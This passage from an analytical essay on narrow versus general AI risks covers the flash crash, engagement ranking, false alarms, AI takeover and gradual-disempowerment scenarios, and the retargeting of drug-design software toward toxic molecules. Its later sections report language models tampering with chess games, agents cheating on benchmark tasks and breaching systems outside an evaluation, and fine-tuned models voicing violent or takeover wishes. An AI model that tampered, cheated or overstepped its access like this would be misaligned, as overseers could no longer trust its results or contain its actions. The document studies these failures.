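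A comparison with an earlier sale is part of the case against the program's objective. Within the previous year, the same company had sold at least as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took twenty minutes. Different market conditions may explain some of this gap, but a program with a minimum price would have slowed down or stopped as prices fell.

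CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed that the sale mattered so much. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume, and that the company made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said that more than half of the company's selling took place while the market was rising. This fits the staff's figures, which show that the program had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

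But total volume is a poor measure of the program's influence, and was a poor objective, because much of it came from traders who bought and resold almost immediately. The staff separately counted investors who wanted to change what they held. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while buyers took only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were around two-fifths of this selling, and more than the gap between sellers and buyers. Prices might still have fallen without the program, since the market was fragile and other people were selling too. CME Group had a commercial interest in showing that its exchange worked properly, but its figure for the steepest part of the fall is still good evidence that other traders did much of the selling by then.

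CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took a middle position in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that "there was no one culprit" but that the markets "went into shock" when the large sale began. The two regulators expressed no view on their staff's conclusions. The program seems to have been a major contributor to the crash in an already vulnerable market.

It is also debatable who was responsible for the mistaken objective. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, quotes a New York Times account that named Waddell & Reed as the seller and Barclays Capital as the program's supplier. According to that account, firms across the markets used the program, and each customer set its own parameters. Either way, this wasn't a bug, because the program did what its user had asked.

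Regulators responded mainly by limiting how far prices could move. The SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers", which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had changed by 10% in the previous five. They covered the S&P 500 from June 2010 and the larger Russell 1000 index from September. Like the inspector in the factory example, a circuit breaker limits the damage without anyone having to correct the objective. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators also proposed that trading firms should have to show that they had considered how their programs would behave in very volatile markets.

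### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies can't directly observe how much someone values a post, so they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and reposts. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. Critics worry that ranking by engagement favours posts that provoke people.

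Users' own choices can easily be mistaken for effects of the ranking. For example, studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States, whom they recruited in February 2023. One feed contained the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

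The table gives the difference engagement ranking made, in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
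| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see tweets like these, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. For political tweets, then, the ranking improved the proxy, engagement, but was worse at showing people what they wanted. Across all tweets, it was slightly better at showing people what they wanted.

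Milli and colleagues also tried a different objective, re-ranking each person's tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different. Stated preferences are therefore also an incomplete proxy if the goal includes how people treat their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets worked better, although Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

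The audit measured immediate reactions to individual tweets, so it couldn't show whether a different feed would change people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, tested this on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025, but the results below are from the 2024 paper.

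The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment that reduced exposure had 727 participants, and the one that increased it had 529.

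Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the trend in American partisan feeling, but each is only two to three points on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. While using the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger, and people who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

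This experiment changed how much hostile content people saw, but not the ranking software's objective. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would show more of them. But the flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Moving them had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on the site, so a platform might be able to show fewer of them at little cost to its business.

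Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election provide evidence against this kind of harm. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to Milli and colleagues, they measured political hostility between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested exposure to politically like-minded sources on Facebook, and Piccardi and colleagues report that this also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

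These findings can all be correct. A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. They also surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the effect might fade. The platforms and elections were different too. Experiments on individual users may also miss the main harm. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, those posts also appear in a newest-first feed. Changing only some users' feeds can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

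Milli and colleagues' audit is good evidence that Twitter's engagement ranking showed users angrier and more hostile political posts in early 2023. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that seeing fewer such posts makes people slightly warmer towards their political opponents, at least for a few days. It is still disputed whether ranking by engagement has made any society more divided.

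### What determined the size of the harm

All three systems did a single job, but they differed in skill:

| System | What its skill consisted of | What gave it reach |
|---|---|---|
| Care software | Predicting costs from insurance claims | Hospitals used its scores to allocate extra care |
| Selling program | Almost none; it followed a fixed rule | Authority to sell $4.1 billion of contracts in closely linked markets |
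| Feed ranking | Predicting what each user will do | It decides what a very large number of people see first |

In both cases, the system's authority and scale mattered far more than its skill. Even a perfect prediction of costs would have given Black patients scores that were too low, because their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. The selling program needed no skill to contribute to a crash, and the same rule would have had no visible effect if the order had been for ten contracts.

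Skill matters more for feeds, since software that is bad at predicting engagement can't find the posts that provoke people. But a two-degree change in one person's feelings is trivial. If feeds seriously harm politics, it is because they reach so many people.

Harm from narrow systems has sometimes spread beyond the domain they worked in. The selling program traded only E-Minis, but the fall spread to shares because other traders linked the two markets.

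### How people found and corrected the errors

The flash crash best fits Garfinkel's hope that failures will be visible and survivable. The problem was obvious within minutes, a pause stopped the fall, and new safeguards followed within weeks. The care software's scores, however, disadvantaged patients for years without causing an event that anybody would investigate. Researchers discovered the error because they had obtained unusually complete data. Outsiders have found evidence of a problem with feeds but still disagree about its size, and Milli and colleagues note that engagement remains the main target for ranking.

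People noticed a possible error in all three cases, but only the crash led quickly to a broad response, and that response still allowed firms to choose bad objectives. We know about these cases only because somebody found the error, so they are not evidence that people usually find such errors. If software gave the wrong patients low scores at a hospital where nobody had compared scores with illness, the error would not appear in any record.

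The flash crash was also unusually easy to reverse, because exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. Hospitals can't undo years of missed care by correcting a patient's score, and no one could recall a missile launched because of a false alarm.

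## Could narrow systems cause a catastrophe?

The narrow systems described so far have harmed individuals and briefly disrupted a market, but none has caused a catastrophe. The computer scientist Alan Bundy argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2017) that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines endanger individual people but not humanity.

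Bundy's examples are a diagnostic program that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover, and a self-driving car that crashes in a situation nobody anticipated. He blamed people's habit of overestimating narrow systems. When a machine beats the best human players at Go, people assume it is clever in other ways too, and then rely on it where it doesn't work. He wanted developers to build systems that detect when a case falls outside their domain and warn their users. Such a warning would help with the unfamiliar disease, but it wouldn't have helped with the software that used cost as a stand-in for medical need, because that software was working within its own domain.

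Bundy allowed, as an exception, that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction by itself.

### A simple system in charge of weapons

Bundy's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which US President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles as they launched, and X-ray lasers would destroy them before they reached space. This had to happen within seconds, so nobody would have time to check the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent, presumably because the Soviet Union would mistake the response for an attack.

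Missile early-warning systems had already raised false alarms, including one set off by a moonrise and another by a flock of geese. Those systems only warned people, who could decide not to retaliate. Bundy recalls that scientists at the UK's Ministry of Defence agreed with his group's analysis when they met, and that the American programme later quietly became saner.

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system checks for missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack in one check out of a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system raises about 0.53 false alarms a year. If a real attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and the system always detects it, the share of alarms that are real is

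$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.53} \approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500. If the system responds automatically, it has a more than 99% chance of responding to at least one false alarm within ten years. If a person correctly rejects 99 out of every 100 false alarms, the chance falls to about 5%. That is a huge improvement, but it would still be an alarming risk of nuclear war.

A wrong objective isn't necessary for this kind of disaster. A system with exactly the right objective could still mistake the moon for a group of missiles. But the objective does affect how sure the system has to be before it responds. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real attack and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm, the system should respond only when the probability of an attack, $p$, satisfies

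$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the system should respond only when an attack is more likely than not, so it should not respond to an alarm with a one in 500 chance of being real. If the developers score the system only on the attacks it misses, $C_{\text{false}}$ is zero and the system responds to the slightest suspicion. This repeats the error of leaving safety out of the factory's objective, and it makes a catastrophe much more likely. Most of the danger still comes from the system's authority to respond without a person's approval.

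The danger here comes more from the nuclear weapons than from the AI, since connecting them to a tripwire would be dangerous too. But nobody would trust a tripwire with them, and a system that performs brilliantly in tests is much easier to trust. Bundy's point that people overestimate narrow systems therefore helps explain why people might give one control of such weapons.

José Hernandez-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, reached a similar conclusion in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017). He had just attended a conference where researchers discussed the usual worries about advanced AI: systems that take goals too literally, resist correction, treat people as resources, tamper with their own rewards or meet situations that nobody tested, such as a cleaning robot finding a gun. He argued that an autonomous system needs intelligence to avoid these problems, so the immediate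 danger is too little intelligence. He suggested worrying about "supersilly robots" before supersmart ones, although he thought people should be wary of giving autonomy to truly intelligent systems in the longer term.

His argument fits the early-warning systems well, because a system that knew more about the moon would have raised fewer false alarms. It fits some of the other worries badly. Stopping designers from changing a system's goals takes considerable ability, so a less intelligent system would be safer in that respect. And as Bensinger's genie illustrates, more intelligence wouldn't correct a wrong objective, such as one that leaves out the harm a false alarm could do.

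### Software that works in a dangerous domain

A system could contribute to a catastrophe without controlling any weapons if it is skilled in a dangerous subject. The Transformer article *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives biology as the obvious example. An expert with bad intentions wouldn't need a general system to develop a biological weapon, only a model that is very good at biology. The article accepts that losing control of AI would require a general system, but it predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

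A 2022 demonstration gave this worry some support. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that uses machine learning to discover drugs, had software that normally searched for useful molecules and penalised any it predicted would be toxic. While preparing for an international security conference on new technologies, they reversed the penalty as an experiment, so that the software rewarded toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, the software took less than six hours to propose tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be toxic, including known chemical weapons.

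Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the review concludes only that people can easily redirect this kind of software towards harm, not that the molecules would have been as toxic as predicted. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from the university where one of the researchers worked, called the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. Chris von Csefalvay, in *A different shade of grey* (2022), thought the fear was unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

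Von Csefalvay's objection is a good one for chemical weapons. Someone who can already find the name of a deadly substance in a library gains little from a longer list. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because a disease that spreads from person to person could do far more damage than a poison, and a new disease might be worse than any that exists.

Biological tools have also improved. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* examines models trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences and images, instead of ordinary text. Researchers have used these models to design working proteins that don't exist in nature. The paper describes "significant dual-use concerns" about current models, meaning that the same ability can serve good and bad purposes. A model that helps design a treatment for a disease might also help someone make the disease worse. These models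 can increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments, which saves time for anyone who uses them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) discuss the same kind of model in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

These are mostly worries about misuse. Urbina and colleagues asked for toxic molecules and got them, so their objective matched what they wanted. The same would be true of a terrorist who used such a system, so specifying the objective better would not prevent this kind of harm.

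A developer could cause the same thing by accidentally reversing the toxicity penalty, but any chemist who looked at the results would soon notice the mistake. A more realistic error would be to leave toxicity out of the objective. The software would then propose some toxic molecules but, unlike Armstrong's drug designer, it would not be optimizing for them.

A design on a computer also can't hurt anyone until people act on it. Somebody has to choose it from thousands of others, obtain the materials, make it, test whether it works as predicted, produce enough of it and get it to its victims. When a company unknowingly develops a harmful drug, each step gives someone who doesn't want to hurt patients a chance to notice. If there were five independent checks and each missed a harmful drug one time in ten, only one harmful drug in 100,000 would get past all five. When someone is trying to cause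 harm, the steps are still difficult and each gives the authorities a chance to intervene, but the people carrying out the steps aren't looking for a reason to stop.

A delayed harm like the one in Armstrong's example could get past every check on an ordinary drug, so the checks might not be independent. But misuse is the more plausible way for a narrow design tool to contribute to a catastrophe, and it doesn't require a wrong objective.

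### Getting what people can measure

Bundy also mentioned that AI might threaten humanity by automating most jobs. He expected a coalition of narrow systems to do this, each handling one clearly defined task, while people coordinated them and dealt with unusual cases. He thought it was an open question whether this would leave people with satisfying work and enough to live on. Such a coalition might be dangerous even if none of its systems were dangerous alone.

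In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a catastrophe could build up from many systems. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A system that has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies, see which ones work and improve. If it has to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, trial and error isn't enough, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to measure a fall in reported crimes than whether crime was prevented, and easier to measure how satisfied people say they are than whether they are living well.

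People and institutions already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Machine learning could widen this gap by searching through a huge number of strategies for meeting the measurable goals. In Christiano's story, this works well at first. Police forces bring complaints down and people feel safer, partly because crime really falls. Later, the easiest way to keep improving the figures is to hide failures and discourage complaints. Companies similarly move from serving customers to manipulating them, because their objective is profit.

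In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice some of these problems and correct the proxies. Eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for them to correct without help, so they use more AI, which also pursues something easy to measure. Millions of systems with simple goals oppose attempts at reform, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Because people really do get richer for a while, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

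He also described a more sudden ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems would behave well in order to gain more of it. They would be useful until a war or other crisis caused many of them to fail at once, and by then people would depend on them too much to recover. This "bang" is less relevant to narrow systems, because it involves systems that understand the world in detail. It also doesn't require a misspecified objective, since the systems might pursue their objective only as a means to influence.

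### Would narrow systems help people steer?

Richard Ngo examined the "whimper" as a possible risk from narrow AI that doesn't plan and act as an agent. He was sceptical because new technologies usually do more good than harm, and he expected powerful narrow systems to improve people's ability to steer the future. Google's search engine, for example, is mostly optimised for things that are easy to measure, yet it gives people much better access to information than before. He also expected people to restrict a technology if it was causing unprecedented harm.

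Ngo's most important objection was that the story requires more than narrow skill. A police system might learn to reduce the number of complaints, but to stop surveys from revealing how much crime there really was, it would have to anticipate the surveys, suppress them and overcome the people who objected. That takes broad reasoning and planning over months or years. A system capable of that could probably also learn from vague instructions, so developers would have less need to give it a crude numerical target. If it understood what they wanted but deceived them anyway, the problem would be the familiar one of a general system with the wrong goals.

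He also doubted that competition would force people to hand over so much power. Large technology companies have plenty of spare cash, governments already regulate sectors such as finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller harms, and politicians don't ruthlessly optimise for measurable results. An automated economy might be easier to understand than today's, because people could measure more of it. Millions of systems with different simple goals might also cancel each other out instead of pushing society in one direction.

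Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in his story pursue goals that are easy to measure, but they can still understand the world in detail. He agreed that AI could make people much better at steering the future, but he worried that they could still lose influence relative to AI. At present, human reasoning is almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future, and AI could take over most of that role.

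Suppose we could measure how much steering people and automated systems do, and that the human amount grows by 3% a year and the automated amount by 30%. Starting from invented values of 100 and 1, the result would be:

| Year | Human steering | Automated steering | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 181 | 190 | 49% |
| 40 | 326 | 36,119 | 0.9% |

People's own ability more than triples, but their share of control falls from nearly all to almost none. The "whimper" depends heavily on the automated systems having the wrong objectives. If they pursue what people want, the small human share is little cause for worry, but if they pursue crude proxies, people may be unable to change course.

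It's less clear that narrow systems can steer in this sense. Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed weakly steers the world towards political division. Christiano compared this to saying that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Any division the feed causes years later is a by-product of what it does in the short term, so improving the feed wouldn't necessarily increase the division. Christiano thought experiments that compare versions of a product and keep the best-scoring one come closer to steering, especially if they cover many users over long periods.

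They also disagreed about how well people would catch bad proxies. Ngo distinguished measurements easy enough to use in training from the more laborious ones people use to judge a system after they deploy it. He argued that a police system trained on complaints would never have practised fooling a careful survey of victims. He also expected thousands of people to spend years studying the most powerful systems. Christiano thought developers would look for systems that did well on the laborious measurements too, and that both kinds of measurement could still differ from what people really wanted. By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, which he had earlier thought was about systems without a good understanding of the world. Christiano thought his own story was probably unrealistic in many of its details.

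Ngo's argument is stronger for narrow systems. A program that only allocates police patrols can produce misleading crime figures, but it can't interfere with a survey. In another discussion of Christiano's story, a participant argued that people can keep correcting bad proxies unless the AI seeks power to prevent them. YouTube's recommendations once maximised clicks, for example, but the company later changed them to take account of human feedback. Someone else agreed that power-seeking is the main way bad proxies could become permanent.

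In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano described a scenario in which people delegate most of the world's work to AI systems. As a group, the systems would become much more powerful than people. People would have no alternative to using them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Programs that each did one job could leave people just as dependent, but the programs wouldn't organise to defend themselves.

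### Losing influence when every system works

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what it was asked to do. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. They think the second reason is easier to overlook.

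In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, so they profit from providing much of what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate if things get bad enough. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might be in the same position.

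Something similar could happen to culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its believers has tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would disappear.

Society could use one institution to control another. For example, the government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them, and humanity might die out.

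This scenario doesn't require anyone to specify an objective badly. A company tells a system to increase profits, and the system does so, but profit has never included everything people care about. Companies currently need human workers and customers, so they can't let them all starve. That limits the damage, much as the inspector did in the factory example. Without that need, the same incomplete objective could do much more harm. Making each AI system follow its instructions more accurately wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault is in what institutions pursue.

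The argument depends on AI being able to do a very wide range of work, but no single system has to do all of it. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into other jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many systems, whose competence can vary. Bundy's coalition of narrow systems could therefore, in principle, cause gradual loss of control if it covered enough jobs. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before every task is automated, so people could lose their economic importance while some jobs still required human workers.

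Critics have questioned both how likely gradual disempowerment is and whether it would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such risks are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a small group seizing extreme power. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI shared people's aims, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it.

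Barnett's comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who still needed food and had children to care about, and the aristocrats' descendants could live well in the new society. None of that is guaranteed if power passes to automated companies. Another critic noted that shareholders usually benefit from companies they barely understand, so people who owned shares in AI-run companies might also do well. That seems right as long as the law protects their property, but anyone who owned nothing would be left out. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments would keep protecting people they no longer needed.

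Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story treats people as too passive. He studied *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until it collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. People have organised against technologies they disliked in the past, and workers losing their jobs to AI would probably do the same. However, Jedlička expects the resulting conflicts to be a major source of disruption themselves.

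Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate a response, and they propose ways to measure and limit AI's influence. They argue that anyone who resists will lose out to competitors who don't. This is plausible for a company, which could go bankrupt, but less convincing for a government whose citizens can still vote and whose army still consists of people. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early stages, when people could do most to change the outcome, and weakens as institutions stop depending on people.

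Narrow systems give people more time to respond. Each new job would need its own data and program, and people would have to connect the programs and do any work the programs didn't cover. As long as this was true, institutions would need a large human workforce. An organisation that can give the same general model thousands of narrow tasks could replace people much faster.

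## Does a narrow task keep a general system within bounds?

A firm that uses a general language model to sort its invoices might assume that the model is as limited in that job as a program that can only sort invoices. Chess is a good test of this assumption because people can give a chess engine and a general model the same goal.

### Winning at chess

A chess engine whose objective is to win compares legal moves and plays the best one it finds. The objective is incomplete, since people also want the engine to follow the rules. The omission does no harm because the engine can only choose legal moves.

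In early 2025 Palisade Research, which assesses risks from new AI systems, told several language models to win against a powerful chess engine. Each model played against Stockfish, a far stronger player, and had space to write out its reasoning. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models entered their moves by running commands on a computer, which also gave them access to the software behind the game. Some models altered the game itself or used Stockfish to choose their own moves.

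*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a press account of hundreds of trials with each model. The table combines its figures with those in López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* and Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*.

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Tried to cheat in 37% of trials |
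| R1 (DeepSeek) | Tried to cheat in 11% of trials |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Tried only after the researchers nudged them towards it |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) and QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Did not try without explicit prompting |

Only o1-preview won any games this way, and it won just 6% of them, so roughly one attempt in six succeeded.

Popular Science suggests that the cheating may come from reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to look for any method that works. That may be part of the explanation, but o3-mini and QwQ are also reasoning models trained this way, and they didn't cheat unprompted.

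The extra options matter in a way that is easy to write down. Let $u(a)$ be the chance that action $a$ wins the game. If a system's options grow from a set $A$ to a larger set $B$ that includes everything in $A$, its best available score can't go down:

$$\max_{a \in A} u(a) \le \max_{a \in B} u(a)$$

A general system is most likely to benefit from unintended options when people give it a task it can't do properly. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of beating Stockfish with legal moves and a 15% chance by tampering. Tampering then makes a win 150 times as likely. Against a beginner whom the model beats 99% of the time with legal moves, the same tampering would lower its chances.

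To tamper with the game, the models needed both access to the computer and enough general knowledge to find a use for it. If o1-preview could only have sent its moves to a referee, it could not have altered the game, whatever else it knew how to do. A chess engine with the same access to the computer as the models would have carried on choosing moves.

### Was it cheating?

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to accuse a model of cheating when it solves its task with the moves available to it. López adds that the researchers may not have told the models clearly enough to play legally. If the models had failed to follow such an instruction, that would have been better evidence of a problem.

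This is a fair criticism of the word "cheating", but it supports the comparison with the chess engine. The researchers left a condition out of the objective, and the omission mattered only for the general models. One of these models wrote that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", which accurately described its instructions.

The exact wording of the prompt also matters. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought that calling the opponent "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview cheat. In a similar chess test the following year, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating fell sharply when one sentence of the prompt was changed from asking agents to beat the best chess algorithms to asking them to show their ability against other players. People can therefore sometimes fix the behaviour by describing what they want more accurately, although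 they would have to know which sentence to change.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make a wider criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes but rarely tested more ordinary explanations, such as an animal making signs almost at random until it got food. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to use proper control conditions and to be more careful about describing models as if they had human motives. By this standard, the chess study is good evidence that general models sometimes go outside the game, but it is weak evidence about why they do so.

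### Narrow jobs for newer agents

In *CheatBench*, a more systematic test, Phan and colleagues gave nine current AI agents jobs in ten categories, including mathematics, board games, protein design and office work. In most of them the agent could find material to cheat with, such as a reference answer or a colleague's submission. An agent was counted as cheating if it deliberately tried to use this material, but not if it just noticed a clue to it. The instructions made it clear from context that the agent should do its own work, for example by describing the job as an interview.

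These are the percentages of cases in which some of the agents tried to cheat:

| Agent | Board games | Office work | Software engineering | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

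(The average includes a measure of how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinions, so it isn't purely a rate of cheating.)

An agent's behavior in one narrow job is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never tried to cheat at board games, but it tried every time in the office work. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which did best overall, tried to cheat in 62% of the mathematics cases. Phan and colleagues also point out that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

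They also tried López's suggestion and told the agents explicitly to do their own work or not to cheat. This often reduced cheating substantially, but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less.

In one of the protein design cases, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that would bind to a target, so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven of its designs failed, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened it in the next step anyway. A program that can only design proteins couldn't have opened the submission and would only have produced another design.

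Agents given a bounded task have also harmed people outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues note that the agents had reduced safeguards, and list reward gaming as a contributing factor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The evaluation was a limited task, but the quickest way to learn how it was scored involved going outside it.

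### Training on one kind of material

Narrow training, or fine-tuning on one kind of material, can change a general model's behavior far beyond that material if the training examples are bad in some way. So it may not limit the model better than a narrow task does, even though it changes the model itself.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a general model on a narrow task can change its behavior outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples didn't discuss violence or power, but the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. A second version, fine-tuned on secure code, didn't do this, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the behavior.

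*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the eight questions were picked for their interesting answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They wrote the beginnings of 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation, and had each model complete every sentence three times. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They measured the effect as the difference between the average scores of the two fine-tuned versions:

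$$\Delta = \text{score}_{\text{secure code}} - \text{score}_{\text{insecure code}}$$

Comparing the insecure-code version of a model with the secure-code version controls for the general damage of fine-tuning, which can make a model behave slightly worse even when the examples are harmless. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs. For the larger of these two, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other. When the sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the secure-code version described ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun and then firing.

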